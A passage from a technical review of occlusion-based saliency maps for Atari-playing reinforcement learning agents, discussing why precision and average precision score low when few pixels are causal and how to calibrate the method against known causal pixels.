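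Beylier and colleagues changed the colour of the bricks to test whether this difference mattered. During training, the DQN and QR-DQN agents lost nearly all their reward on the recoloured game, while the A2C and PPO agents played about as well as before. As a control, they recoloured a similar number of pixels in the score and the wall above the bricks, which had no measurable effect on any of the four agents. The maps had pointed to a weakness that the normal game scores did not reveal.

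A possible cause is the replay buffer, a store of past experiences that DQN and QR-DQN reuse in training. With large buffers, the share for the bricks rose from about 25 to 60 per cent. DQN agents with smaller buffers also coped better with recoloured bricks, but the effect was weaker for QR-DQN. These results come from only three agents per setting.

Beylier and colleagues also built versions of Pong with two balls and different rewards. In one version the second ball earned nothing, but it still received part of the saliency, and the agents sometimes went for it. In 100 trials where trained agents could reach only one of the two balls, they most often chose the ball with the larger share of the saliency.

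These experiments address much of the criticism by Atrey and colleagues because they test claims about objects by changing the objects. They support the shares assigned to whole objects more than the exact pixels highlighted within them. A large object can get a large share just because it contains many pixels, so comparing algorithms on the same screens is more informative than comparing the bricks with the ball.

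Beylier and colleagues repeated their main analyses with two gradient methods and the blur of Greydanus and colleagues to check that the findings did not depend on one method. All three showed that DQN and QR-DQN relied heavily on the bricks. But Beylier and colleagues measured the blur's effect by adding up the squared changes of all units in the last hidden layer. The resulting map does not depend on the output layer, to which Noise Sensitivity responded too little in the test by Huber and colleagues. It shows which image regions affect the network's internal representation, including parts of that representation that may not influence the choice of action.

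In the Pong variants, the blur and gradient methods placed more than 60 per cent of their saliency on the background, while layer-wise relevance propagation placed more on the objects. Beylier and colleagues take this as support for their choice of main method. A map that concentrates on objects is easier to read but not necessarily more faithful, because an agent may use the background. Some of the blur's background saliency may also be smearing, because its mask extends well beyond a ball of a few pixels.

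## Why a map scores badly when few pixels matter

Tests on trained agents can't show whether a map marks the right pixels, because nobody knows which pixels the agents use. Maier and colleagues therefore rebuilt the Atari console so that researchers could check an explanation against a machine they fully understand.

### A console with known workings

The Atari 2600 has a processor that runs the game's program from a cartridge, 128 bytes of working memory and a graphics chip. The chip doesn't store a picture, so the program must change the chip's settings line by line while the television draws the screen. Maier and colleagues wrote two software versions of this machine, one in the programming language Julia and one in JAX, a Python library for numerical computing. They compared both with XITARI, the emulator that DeepMind released with its deep Q-network. On all 64 games, the working memory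 matched byte for byte and the screen matched pixel for pixel.

The comparison covered 30 frames of memory and 60 frames of screen per game after start-up, about half a second and one second of play, so differences could still appear later. It also exposed a fault in XITARI. One game takes random numbers from cartridge memory that the program never sets. XITARI filled this memory using the clock, so the same actions produced different pictures on each run. In a perturbation test that reran this game for every change, some of those differences would look like effects of the change.

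Both versions can also calculate gradients. A program step such as "jump if this bit is set" has no useful gradient, because a slight change in the bit does nothing until the decision flips. Maier and colleagues therefore pair the exact result of such a step with a smooth substitute:

value = soft + sg(hard − soft),

where "hard" is the exact result, "soft" is the smooth one, and sg marks a term that the gradient calculation treats as constant. The soft terms cancel in the value, so the machine still computes exactly what the original would, while the gradient comes from the soft term alone. The size of this gradient depends on how steep the substitute is. In one example, steepness settings of 2, 6 and 20 gave peak gradients of 0.53, 1.00 and 0.15 relative to the largest, although the picture was the same each time. The ground truth is therefore the machine's mechanism, and the gradient is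 one more thing to check against it.

Their main example uses the original Space Invaders program, 35 seconds after start-up. Pushing the joystick right moves the player's cannon. But the program stores the cannon's position as a whole-number column, so a tiny change in the joystick signal doesn't move it. The plain gradient from joystick to screen is therefore zero at every pixel, which wrongly suggests that the joystick has no effect.

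Maier and colleagues then let the position vary smoothly by interpolating between neighbouring columns. The entire gradient for "right" now fell on the cannon's moving edges. They also calculated which joystick direction would move the cannon to the right, and got +35.7 for right, −35.7 for left and 0 for up and down, which matches the wiring. The plain gradient is 0 for all four directions, which is correct for up and down but wrong for left and right. Someone who didn't know the machine couldn't tell which zeros were correct.

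A perturbation test should find the joystick's effect without smoothing, because it switches the joystick from released to pressed, lets the game run and compares the pictures. The same approach could find causal sets inside the console. Changing each of the 128 bytes in working memory to each of its 255 other values takes 128 × 255 = 32,640 runs, and comparing the resulting screens would show which single bytes affect each pixel at that moment.

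The earlier study *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) applied popular neuroscience methods to a classic microprocessor, whose workings are known. One of these methods was lesioning, which disables one part at a time and is closely related to occlusion. As Maier and colleagues summarise the results, the methods found structure that looked meaningful but did not recover how the processor is organised, even with unlimited data.

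The console does not yet provide a score for occlusion maps. Maier and colleagues say they leave ranking attribution methods and studying trained agents for later work. Knowing the console's wiring also does not reveal which pixels an agent uses, because the console turns joystick signals and memory into pictures, while an agent turns pictures into actions.

No published study appears to have scored occlusion against a known set of causal pixels on Atari screens. The closest is *Reconstructing Actions To Explain Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), which tested how well an agent's actions can be reconstructed from the attributions for a feature such as food or ghosts. In two versions of Pac-Man, covering one input element at a time gave the best reconstruction from the food attributions. This is evidence that the attributions carry information about the agent's choices, but it does not show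 whether they mark the right pixels. The calculations below show how a low score could arise when few pixels matter, but they do not establish the cause of any measured result.

### Patch blur around a small region

Three measures are common when the causal set is known. Precision is the share of flagged pixels that are causal, and is usually reported with recall, the share of causal pixels that the map flags. Average precision needs no threshold. It is the mean of the precision values measured at each causal pixel going down the map's ranking. AUROC, used above for the tissue slides, counts a tie between a causal and a non-causal pixel as half a correct ranking.

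Suppose an 84 × 84 input contains one square block of causal pixels, away from the edges. The model is additive, every causal pixel has the same effect when covered, and covering any other pixel has none. A 5 × 5 patch moves at stride 1, each score goes to the centre of its patch, and the unscored margin counts as 0. If the tester flags every pixel with a score other than 0, a block of side w and a patch of side k give

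precision = w²/(w + k − 1)².

| Causal block | Causal density | Precision | Average precision | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 1 | 0.014% | 1/25 = 4% | 0.15 | 0.998 |
| 2 × 2 | 0.057% | 4/36 = 11% | 0.37 | 0.999 |
| 5 × 5 | 0.35% | 25/81 = 31% | 0.98 | above 0.999 |
| 10 × 10 | 1.4% | 100/196 = 51% | 0.99 | above 0.999 |
| 20 × 20 | 5.7% | 400/576 = 69% | above 0.99 | above 0.999 |

In every row, the map flags the whole block, so recall is 100 per cent, but it also flags a rim two pixels wide. That rim makes up most of the flagged area when the block is small and less than a third of it when the block is 20 × 20.

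The first row shows how far the measures can disagree about one map. The single causal pixel ties with 24 others for first place and ranks above the remaining 7,031. Its AUROC is 1 − 12/7,055, or 0.998. If chance decides the order of the tied pixels, the causal pixel is equally likely to land in any place from 1 to 25, and the expected average precision is

(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/25)/25 = 0.153.

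Software that treats the tied pixels as a single step gives 1/25, or 0.04, so two programs can give very different scores for the same map. Both scores are well above chance, since a random ranking has an expected average precision of about 0.0013 here. The score of 0.15 is more than a hundred times that.

Precision depends on the size of each causal region as well as the total number of causal pixels. If 100 causal pixels form one block, the precision is 51 per cent. If they are far apart, the map flags a separate set of 25 pixels for each one and the precision falls to 4 per cent, although the causal density is 1.4 per cent in both cases.

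Averaging over all covering patches removes the tie because, as shown earlier, it leaves a single peak at the causal pixel. Average precision and AUROC then both rise to 1. But if the tester still flags every pixel above 0, precision falls from 4 to 1.2 per cent, because the averaged map has 81 such pixels.

The peak is fairly robust to noise. The causal pixel has an averaged score of 1, and its four nearest neighbours have 0.8. Two adjacent pixels share 20 of their 25 patches, so the difference between their averages depends only on the five patches that each pixel does not share. If every patch score has independent noise with a standard deviation of σ, the noise in this difference has a standard deviation of √10 × σ/25, or 0.13σ. Even when σ is 1, as large as the effect, a given neighbour scores higher than the causal pixel only about 6 per cent of the time. This calculation does not cover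 errors that neighbouring patches share, which averaging cannot remove.

A larger stride brings the ties back. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) uses 12 × 12 zero-filled patches at a stride of 8. Averaging would then leave between 16 and 144 pixels tied for first place around a single causal pixel, depending on where that pixel falls on the grid. The map's expected average precision would range from 0.21 with 16 tied pixels to 0.04 with 144. Such a map can still show which part of a photograph matters, but it can't locate a single pixel.

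Blur also hurts the ranking when effects differ in size. Suppose one causal pixel has an effect of 1 and another, far away, has an effect of 0.1. Both exceed the threshold, so they count equally as causal, but the map ranks them by size. In the averaged map at stride 1 with 5 × 5 patches, 68 non-causal pixels around the strong one score above 0.1. The weak pixel therefore ranks 70th, and average precision is (1 + 2/70)/2, or 0.51.

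A ranking can also be good overall and still miss some of the most important items. *FlyHack* (2026) tests explanations of a model of the fly's visual system whose structure follows the wiring of real neurons. It replaced 604 connections one at a time, measured the effect of each replacement, and used the results to check two gradient-based attribution methods. Both methods generally ranked the important connections highly. But one set of tests covered several combinations of model and behaviour, each with its own top 20 connections, and across all of them Integrated Gradients placed 127 of the top-20 connections below its own top 40. The other method did the same with 72.

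Neither method moves a patch across an image, so patch blur cannot be the reason. Such misses can occur without lowering AUROC much, because a connection ranked 60th out of 604 still ranks above 90 per cent of the others. But someone who studies only the top 20 or 40 connections never sees it.

### False alarms from the occluder

The rim around a small object is an error close to the right place. An occluder can also change the output where there is nothing to hide, for example because the network reacts to a grey square on a black background. Such false alarms matter more when the causal density is low, because more non-causal pixels are available to produce them. If a map flags a share t of the causal pixels and a share a of the others, and the causal density is d, then

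precision = dt/(dt + (1 − d)a).

Suppose a map flags every causal pixel and 1 per cent of the others, whatever the density of causal pixels. On an 84 × 84 input with a density of 0.1 per cent, it flags 7 causal pixels and about 70 others, so only 9 per cent of the flagged pixels are causal. At a density of 20 per cent, it flags 1,411 causal pixels and about 56 others, so 96 per cent are causal.

If the map only distinguishes flagged from unflagged pixels, its AUROC is 0.995 at both densities. Because the number of causal pixels doesn't affect the score, AUROC is useful for comparing error rates between inputs. It is less useful to someone who wants to act on the flagged pixels, since a map can score 0.995 whether most of them are right or wrong. If the map flags every causal pixel, half of the flagged pixels are wrong once the false-alarm rate is about equal to the density. When only one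 of 7,056 pixels is causal, a single false alarm makes half of the flagged pixels wrong.

Comparisons of precision between games are unreliable because the share of pixels that are causal differs from game to game. *Emergent Sparsity in Frozen Random CNN Feature Extractors for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) estimates that about 5 variables describe the state of Pong and more than 40 describe Space Invaders. Suppose, for illustration, that an agent used all of them and that each corresponded to four causal pixels. Pong would then have 20 causal pixels and Space Invaders 160. If a map detected every causal pixel and wrongly flagged 1 per cent of the others, its precision would be 22 per cent in Pong and 70 per cent in Space Invaders. A reader could conclude that the method works better on Space Invaders, although its error rates are the same in both games.

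The chance level depends on the size of the target and on the measure. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026) measures the share of a map's total attribution that falls inside the object's outline in 1,000 ImageNet pictures. The objects cover 18 per cent of the picture on average, so a random map scores 0.18. In the paper's pointing test, which checks whether the map's highest point hits the target, a random point scores 0.61. Grad-CAM's pointing score of 0.55 on one network was therefore below chance, whereas an attribution share of 0.55 would be about three times the chance level.

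One way to detect false alarms is to compare the effect of interest with the effect of a change that should not matter. *Compared to What?* (2026) makes this argument for language models. A model's answer may change when the gender of a person in the prompt is swapped, but it may change as much when the prompt is reworded without altering its meaning. In that case, the effect can't be attributed to gender. For occlusion, the corresponding comparison is with patches that cover no causal pixels. The share of these patches whose score exceeds the flagging threshold estimates the false-alarm rate.

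This rate is per patch, and converting patch scores to pixel scores can increase it. If 64 of the 6,400 positions of a 5 × 5 patch are false alarms, placing each score at the patch's centre marks 64 wrong pixels. Averaging spreads each score over 25 pixels, so 64 isolated false alarms can give non-zero scores to up to 1,600 pixels, or 23 per cent of the input. Most of those scores are weak, and a threshold after averaging can remove them, but flagging every non-zero pixel would make a clean map look very poor.

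### A fill that matches the background

Under the linear formula for fills, a black occluder gives empty areas of a mostly black Atari screen a score of 0, even where a bright pixel would change the output. This prevents many false alarms but causes misses if the causal set contains empty pixels.

The earlier model adds up the brightness of the right half of the screen. Here the screen is 84 × 84 pixels, with a white 2 × 2 ball well inside that half. If black is the only allowed replacement, the causal set contains only the ball's four pixels. If any brightness is allowed and the threshold is 0.1, the set contains all 3,528 pixels in the right half, because lighting up any of the others would raise the output. The table shows how well two occlusion maps match each set, using 5 × 5 patches at stride 1, centre placement and every non-zero score.

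| Fill used for the map | Only black allowed (4 causal pixels) | Any brightness allowed (3,528 causal pixels) |
|---|---|---|
| Black | Precision 11%, recall 100% | Precision 100%, recall 1% |
| Grey | Precision 0.1%, recall 100% | Precision 95%, recall 91% |

The black map marks 36 pixels around the ball, and the grey map marks 3,360 pixels, nearly all in the right half. The black map shows what happens when something disappears, and the grey map shows what happens when an area turns grey. Each map therefore scores badly against the causal set for the other change, even though neither contains a measurement error.

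For the black map, the ranking measures also fall almost to chance on the larger set. Only 36 of the 3,528 causal pixels rank above the non-causal pixels, and the rest tie with them at 0. AUROC and average precision are both about 0.505, compared with 0.5 for a random ranking. Half of the pixels in this set are causal, so a shortage of causal pixels can't explain the low scores.

*FlyHack* found a milder form of the same mismatch. Its attribution methods ranked the important connections highly under every replacement value it tried, but the effect sizes were meaningful only for the value that the attribution had assumed. In the brightness example, the ranking fails too, because the black fill gives nearly all of the causal pixels the same score.

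### Tiny and empty causal sets

A score can also be low because average precision penalizes small ranking errors heavily when few pixels are causal. If there is only one causal pixel, average precision is 1 divided by its rank, so it falls from 1 to 0.5 if one other pixel ranks higher, and to 0.1 if nine do. A single non-causal pixel ranked above 400 causal ones lowers average precision only to 0.986, provided the causal pixels come next.

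Flagging a fixed number of pixels causes a similar problem. If a tester always flags the top 20 pixels and only four are causal, precision can't exceed 20 per cent, even for a perfect ranking. A low value then reflects how many pixels the tester chose in advance to flag.

If no pixel is causal, the correct map is blank, but none of these measures can give it a good score. Recall is zero divided by zero, average precision has no causal pixels to average over, and AUROC has no pairs of causal and non-causal pixels to compare. Precision is undefined if the map flags nothing and 0 if it flags anything.

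Empty causal sets can realistically occur in Atari games. In Freeway, the player guides a chicken across a busy road. *Emergent Sparsity in Frozen Random CNN Feature Extractors for Deep Reinforcement Learning* reports that pressing "up" in every frame earns about 65 per cent of the optimal reward without using the picture. An agent that had learned only this rule would get a respectable score, but the causal set for its choice of action would be empty in every state, so any occlusion map with clear marks would be wrong.

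The number of causal pixels also depends on which output the map explains. A network that always chooses "up" may still calculate action values that vary with the picture. If the value of "up" varies between 50 and 60 while the value of every other action stays below 40, many pixels may affect the value of "up" without affecting the choice. Only a map of the value would then have causal pixels to show.

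A causal set can also be empty because the test changes only one pixel at a time, as with the two white pixels earlier. Suppose an agent switches from "left" to "right" when at least two of a ball's four pixels go dark. Blackening any one pixel doesn't change the choice, so the causal set for black replacements is empty, but covering the whole ball with a patch does. Scoring the map against single pixels would count the ball as a false alarm, even though the map shows a real effect that the definition of the causal set excludes.

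How a program handles undefined scores can change a study's result. Suppose a tester makes maps for 100 states, 40 of which have an empty causal set, and the average precision over the other 60 is 0.8. The overall mean is 0.48 if the program records 0 for the empty states and 0.8 if it leaves them out, but leaving them out means the mean doesn't measure whether the maps were blank when they should have been. The study can measure this separately by reporting the number of empty states and the share of them with false alarms.

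### Telling the causes apart

The average score does not show why a map did badly, but the position of the errors usually narrows it down.

| Cause | Where the errors are | What makes them change |
|---|---|---|
| Patch blur | In a rim around the causal pixels, 2 pixels wide for a 5 × 5 patch or 4 pixels wide after averaging | A smaller patch narrows the rim |
| False alarms from the occluder | Away from the causal pixels, often over empty areas or sharp edges | Another fill moves them, weakens them or reverses their sign |
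| A fill equal to the background | On causal pixels whose score is exactly 0 | A fill with a different brightness gives them a score |
| A tiny causal set | In the few places just above the causal pixels in the ranking | A different rule for ties changes the score but not the map |
| An empty causal set | Anywhere the map has marks | A different threshold, target output or set of allowed replacements may fill the set |

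A causal pixel can also score exactly 0 because something elsewhere in the picture substitutes for it, in which case changing the fill may not help. With a trained network, a false alarm next to an object can also look like blur. Using a smaller patch would remove blur but may leave the false alarm's score in place.

Several causes can lower the same map's precision, and removing the most obvious one may not help much. Suppose the causal set is a 2 × 2 ball, a 5 × 5 patch adds a rim of 32 pixels around it, and the occluder produces false alarms at 1 per cent of the other positions, or about 70 pixels. Precision is then 4/106, or 3.8 per cent. Removing the rim raises it only to 5.4 per cent, while removing the false alarms raises it to 11 per cent. In this case, it is therefore better to change the fill before the patch size, even though people would probably notice the blurred ball first.

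## Calibrating the method on inputs whose causal pixels are known

A tester can establish which pixels are causal by planting a feature in the data and verifying that the model uses it, by building a model with a known rule, or by changing each pixel in turn and recording the effect. Running the occlusion method on these inputs shows which settings work and how much error remains.

### Planting a feature

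Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023), in *XAI-TRIS*, planted T-shaped and L-shaped figures, each made of four squares, in images of 64 × 64 pixels with a background of independent noise, smoothed noise or a photograph. They trained linear, fully connected and convolutional networks to tell two classes apart. In the simplest problem, the image contained either a T near the top left corner or an L near the bottom right. In a harder one, the figure appeared at a random place and angle. In another, both figures were always present, and the class depended on whether they had the same sign.

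The study compared sixteen explanation methods with four baselines that don't use the network: random values, the image itself, and the Sobel and Laplace filters, which detect edges. Several methods did no better than these baselines on some problems. With smoothed noise behind the figures, the Laplace filter beat nearly all the methods both when the figure moved and when the class depended on the two signs.

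The figure was easy for the edge filter to find. Clark and colleagues smoothed the figures over 1.5 pixels and this background over 10, so the figure's outline was probably among the sharpest details in the image. The other methods still located the figure less well despite having access to the network, and the easy target does not justify their worse results.

A more basic problem is that planting a feature determines where the evidence is in the data, but the causal pixels depend on which evidence the model uses. Cai, Ardoin and colleagues point out in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme* that training does not guarantee that a model uses every relevant feature. A network might recognise the T by its crossbar alone, and a correct map would then leave the stem blank. Clark and colleagues acknowledge this and designed their scores to penalise omissions less heavily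 than marks outside the figures.

The model may also use pixels outside the planted feature. Suppose one pixel contains a signal s plus noise n, and a background pixel contains only the same noise. A network can recover the signal by subtracting the second pixel from the first. Covering the background pixel with 0 changes the output from s to s + n, so the pixel belongs to the causal set even though it contains no information about the class on its own. Statisticians call it a suppressor variable. Clark and colleagues count a mark on such a pixel as an error because they want to know which pixels are related to the class, but the mark is correct if the goal is to find which pixels the network uses. Their smoothed backgrounds contain many potential suppressors, so the low scores there reflect both real errors and marks that correctly show what the network uses.

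Anyone calibrating an occlusion map has to verify that the trained network relies on the planted pixels. One test is to swap the planted features of two images and leave everything else unchanged. If the predicted class follows the feature in nearly every pair, the feature dominates the decision. The tester can then change the planted pixels one at a time to find which ones the network uses, and cover areas elsewhere to look for suppressors. Planting a small shortcut in ordinary photographs makes the test images more realistic, and estimated Shapley values can divide the shortcut's effect among its pixels. But a shortcut strong enough to dominate may be easier to locate than the evidence a network normally uses, so the calibration may overstate the method's accuracy.

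The hint that Greydanus and colleagues planted for their Atari agents belongs to this family, although they did not verify it pixel by pixel.

### Building a model with a known rule

Testers who write a model's rule themselves don't have to guess what it learned. In *XAI-Units*, Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) set the weights of small networks by hand so that each network shows one kind of behaviour, and paired each with artificial data. They call these pairs unit tests, after the short programs that check individual software functions. Some networks compute a logical AND or OR, some have one feature that cancels another, and others respond to a feature whose value is zero, as a heart monitor should respond to a pulse of zero. Lee and colleagues built the models as well as the data because, they argue, the right answers derived from artificial data may be wrong for an imperfectly trained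 model. Their tests also exposed a discrepancy in how a popular explanation library implements a method, which tests on a network with unknown causal pixels would not reliably reveal.

Most of the hand-built networks in *XAI-Units* work on tables of numbers. Brandt, Strisciuglio and colleagues (2027), in *BEAM*, which they presented at the pattern recognition conference ICPR in August 2026, extended the approach to images with hand-designed convolutional networks and vision transformers. They tested several widely used methods and found four kinds of error:

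- The methods explained pixels that raise the output and pixels that lower it with unequal accuracy.
- They highlighted every instance of a concept, even when only some instances affected the output.
- They misrepresented non-linear relations between input and output.
- They did not show that an image belonged to a class because something was absent.

An occlusion map should avoid the second error, at least with a harmless fill, because covering an instance that the model ignores doesn't change the output. It is more prone to the last error, because a fill that matches the background doesn't change empty areas.

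Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) found the same weakness with absent features in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*. They edited sentences for the language model GPT-2 Small, either adding a clause that expressed a sentiment or deleting the only sentiment word. They then tested how well attribution methods identified which of the model's internal features the edit had changed. The AUROC was 0.792 for insertions and 0.520 for deletions, where chance is 0.5. A calibration set for Atari agents should therefore include states in which an absence matters, such as those where an agent stays put because no enemy is near.

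It is sometimes enough to know which inputs could have influenced the output, without knowing how important each one is. The DiFull test in *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods* (Rao, 2022) identifies these inputs, and any importance assigned to an input disconnected from the output is certainly wrong.

Maier and colleagues object that when a hand-built model is simple enough to know completely, the explanation is essentially the model itself, so an explanation method has little to get wrong. With occlusion, a trained network may also mistake a grey square for an object, whereas a rule that adds up brightness responds to the square exactly as the arithmetic predicts. Hand-built models are good for testing blur, stride, signs, redundancy and the code, but they can't show how often an occluder causes such errors in a trained network.

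### Changing every element

The third approach starts from the trained network and measures the causal set directly. *FlyHack* did this for its 604 connections and two behaviours in ten trained copies of the fly model. It repeated each intervention three times because GPU calculations can vary slightly between runs. The sets of the 20 and 40 strongest connections were the same in every repeat, but the order of the connections with almost no effect was less certain. The threshold for a causal set should be well above any difference between identical runs.

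The replacement value also has to come from inputs other than the one being tested. *FlyHack* first replaced a connection's signal with that signal's average over the film under test. This average still carried information about the film, so the main results use averages from other films. Filling an image patch with its own mean colour has the same flaw because, like a blur, it preserves the patch's total brightness. Using the mean colour of other images avoids this.

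Exhaustive testing needs no assumption about what the network learned, and it includes the network's unusual responses to unfamiliar inputs. Including those responses is also a limitation, since some pixels may be in the set only because a lone white dot on a black screen is unlike the network's training images.

These approaches work best together. A test on a hand-built model can show within minutes whether the code is correct. Exhaustive testing of the trained network then identifies the sets of causal pixels used to choose the settings.

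### Defining and checking the set

Take an Atari agent that receives 84 × 84 × 4 values and outputs action values. The tester first fixes three things in writing.

1. **Target output:** the value of the preferred action minus that of the runner-up.
2. **Intervention:** set one screen position to black, mid-grey or white in all four frames.
3. **Threshold:** one tenth of the median difference between the two actions over all the states.

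This takes at most 3 × 7,056 + 1 = 21,169 runs per state. The threshold should be the same for every state. If it were a tenth of each state's own difference, a negligible change would count as causal whenever two actions were nearly tied. Any threshold is partly arbitrary, so it makes sense to recompute the final scores with half and double the threshold.

The map and the causal set must use the same target output. In one part of an experiment by Xie and Al-Moubayed, three attribution methods explained a small classifier attached to a language model, while the interventions measured the language model's own preference between two words. The methods agreed fairly well with each other, with rank correlations of 0.42 to 0.80, but their correlations with the measured effect sizes were only 0.20 to 0.28. Xie and Al-Moubayed conclude that agreement between methods is no evidence of faithfulness.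 Some of the disagreement between the methods and the measured effects may come from comparing two different outputs.

A positive control changes something that should affect the target output and checks that it does. Before scoring any method, Xie and Al-Moubayed checked whether each edit moved the model's preference for "wonderful" over "awful" in the expected direction. It did for 77 per cent of the deletions and 70 per cent of the insertions. The output responded to deletions at least as reliably as to insertions, so an insensitive output does not explain why the methods failed on deletions. For a game agent, a positive control might remove the ball by editing the game's memory, so that the game itself draws the altered screen.

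Two negative controls detect different faults. The first adds a step between the occluder and the network that always turns one block of the screen black. The occluder's changes inside this block never reach the network, so every patch that lies entirely within the block must score exactly 0, and any other score indicates an error in the code. The second control takes pixels that had no effect when occluded one at a time and occludes them in groups. If the output clearly changes, either the pixels matter jointly or the occluder is disturbing the network. Repeating the control with another fill can help to tell which.

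Negative controls need to be a fair sample. Xie and Al-Moubayed drew their comparison features at random, and they warn against choosing from those that the method under test ranks highest, since this forces the method's score down. Choosing only empty corners of the screen would inflate the score, because few methods mark them.

### Tuning on some states and testing on others

A tester can't use the same states both to choose the settings and to report how well they work. Suppose a tester tries 21 equally good settings, and each measured score has an independent random error of 0.02. The highest-scoring setting will look about 0.04 better than it is. If the settings share some of their error, this bias is smaller but doesn't disappear. Consecutive game frames are nearly identical, so each game should go entirely into either the tuning group or the test group.

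A reasonable first grid combines three patch sizes (1 × 1, 3 × 3 and 7 × 7) with three fills, such as black, the mean colour and a blur. Each of the two larger patches can produce three maps: stride 1 with the score at the centre, stride 1 with averaging, and a stride equal to the patch width. With the single map for 1 × 1 patches, this gives seven maps per fill, or 21 in all. They require 59,592 runs per state, all at stride 1, because these include the runs needed for the longer strides. Changing how patch scores are turned into pixel scores requires no extra runs, so it is worth testing.

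The tester takes the setting with the best average on the tuning states, runs it once on the test states, and changes nothing afterwards. If several settings are within random error of the best, the one that needs the least compute is the sensible choice.

### Baselines and the display threshold

A map can score well above chance even if it contains no information about the agent. Suppose a black screen shows ten equally bright objects of 2 × 2 pixels and the agent responds to only one of them. Ranking the pixels by brightness ties all 40 object pixels for first place. With ties broken at random, the expected average precision is 0.18, about 100 times that of a random ranking, although the brightness of the pixels doesn't depend on the agent. An occlusion map that scored 0.15 on this screen would therefore be far above chance but still worse than ranking the pixels by brightness.

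Every calibration should include the baselines of Clark and colleagues: a random map, an edge filter and the raw image. Each baseline is scored on the same test states as the occlusion map. The comparison should use the difference between the two scores in each state, which removes much of the variation due to some states being harder than others. Resampling whole games then gives a realistic margin of error.

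The scores so far concern rankings, but a person looking at a map sees colours, and someone has to decide which scores are large enough to show. The non-causal pixels can settle this:

1. In each tuning state, take the pixels that are too far from any causal pixel for the patch to blur into them. With averaged 7 × 7 patches, this means more than six pixels away horizontally or vertically.
2. Record the highest absolute score among these pixels.
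3. Choose the threshold that this highest score exceeds in only 5 of 100 states.

About one map in twenty should then show a false mark away from the causal pixels. If closer to one in eight maps of the test states show one, the threshold is too low for general use. The same kind of threshold also applies to states without causal pixels, where every mark is false. Because thresholding hides weak causal pixels, the report should also give the share of causal pixels above the threshold.

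The procedure fails if the plotting software rescales each map's scores to fill the colour scale. A map whose largest score is 0.01 then looks as vivid as one whose largest score is 10, and a map that should be blank is covered in marks.

### Averaging over different densities

Even a random ranking has a high average precision in states with many causal pixels. In Clark and colleagues' images, the two fixed figures cover 12.5 per cent of the pixels before smoothing enlarges them, while the thinner moving figure covers 1.6 per cent. A random map's precision is therefore roughly eight times as high for the fixed figures as for the moving one.

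A simple correction puts chance at 0 and a perfect ranking at 1. With AP for the average precision and d for the causal density, the rescaled average precision is

(AP − d)/(1 − d).

Rescaling can reverse the ranking of two maps. Suppose one map scores 0.30 in a state with a density of 0.001 and another scores 0.45 in a state with a density of 0.30. Their rescaled scores are (0.30 − 0.001)/0.999 = 0.30 and (0.45 − 0.30)/0.70 = 0.21, so the first map covers 30 per cent of the distance between chance and a perfect score, and the second covers 21 per cent. A map that does worse than chance gets a negative value.

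The formula uses the density as the expected score of a random ranking, but the density is slightly too low when there are few causal pixels. With four causal pixels among 7,056, the density is 0.0006 and the exact expected score is 0.0018. The difference hardly affects the result, but a tester with very small inputs should use the exact value.

Blücher and colleagues found a similar problem in pixel flipping, where the score for removing pixels in random order depends on the fill. If random removal leaves an average probability of 0.8, a method that removes the least relevant pixels first can improve on that by at most 0.2. They measure each method's gain over random order, both when the least relevant pixels are removed first and when the most relevant are. The sum of the two gains is a score whose maximum is always 1.

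Raw averages can even reverse a comparison between two methods if the methods were tested on different mixtures of states. In this example, method A is better at both densities:

| | Density 0.001 | Density 0.30 | States at each density | Raw average | Rescaled average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 0.30 | 0.45 | 80 and 20 | 0.33 | 0.28 |
| Method B | 0.20 | 0.40 | 20 and 80 | 0.36 | 0.15 |

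Method B has the higher raw average only because four fifths of its states are dense. This can happen when a reader compares two papers that used different games, or when a program drops the states in which one method failed.

Even after rescaling, states are not equally hard, because a single wrong pixel lowers the score far more when few pixels are causal. Results should therefore also be broken down by the share of pixels that are causal, for example none, up to 0.1 per cent, 0.1 to 1 per cent, 1 to 10 per cent and more than 10 per cent. Each band needs the number of states, the raw and rescaled average precision, the baseline scores and the share of maps with false marks. Average precision is undefined for states with no causal pixels, so that band can include only the number of states and the share of maps with false marks.

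### Tests that resemble the method

A causal set made by changing single pixels favours methods that change single pixels. The extreme case is occlusion with a 1 × 1 black patch. If black is the only replacement allowed in the causal set, the absolute scores in the map are the same numbers that the tester compared with the threshold, so every causal pixel ranks above every other pixel and average precision is 1 by construction. This setting would always win the tuning, but its score is not evidence that it is a good setting. It is still a useful check, because any score below 1 reveals a programming error.

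Xie and Al-Moubayed avoided a less obvious version of the same problem. The SHAP method they tested compares each input with a set of reference inputs, and they used ordinary training sentences as the references. If they had used the unedited sentence instead, the attribution scores would have been proportional to the changes the scores were supposed to predict.

*FlyHack* measured how much it helps for a method to make the same assumption as the test. It scored two methods, edge attribution patching (a linear estimate of the effect of changing a connection) and Integrated Gradients. One version of each method assumed that the connection is set to zero, and another assumed that its signal is replaced with the average from other films. The test used that average for both versions. The rank correlations are averages over the two behaviours, and the last column is the share of each method's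 top 20 connections that were in the true top 20.

| Method | Assumed replacement | Rank correlation | AUROC | Precision in top 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | Zero | 0.13 | 0.933 | 0.485 |
| Attribution patching | Average, as in the test | 0.87 | 0.970 | 0.655 |
| Integrated Gradients | Zero | 0.06 | 0.918 | 0.440 |
| Integrated Gradients | Average, as in the test | 0.48 | 0.947 | 0.505 |

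In *FlyHack*, the mismatched replacement almost eliminated agreement on the order of all 604 connections, but it did much less harm to the search for the most important ones. It also affected the order of the strongest connections. For attribution patching, the correlation among them rose from 0.13 to 0.78 when the replacement matched. A calibration used only to find the most important pixels may therefore still hold if the fill changes, but one that relies on the size of the scores, such as one used to set a display threshold, needs the same fill as the final maps. *FlyHack* tested connections in one type of network, so the exact figures can't be assumed to hold for pixels.

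Cai and colleagues argue that testing a map with a different fill from the one used to make it can bias the evaluation, because most attribution scores are meaningful only relative to their own replacement value. But a test with only the matching fill can't show whether the map depends on that fill. Reporting both results shows whether the map is correct under its own fill and whether the pixels it marks still affect the model's output when something else covers them.

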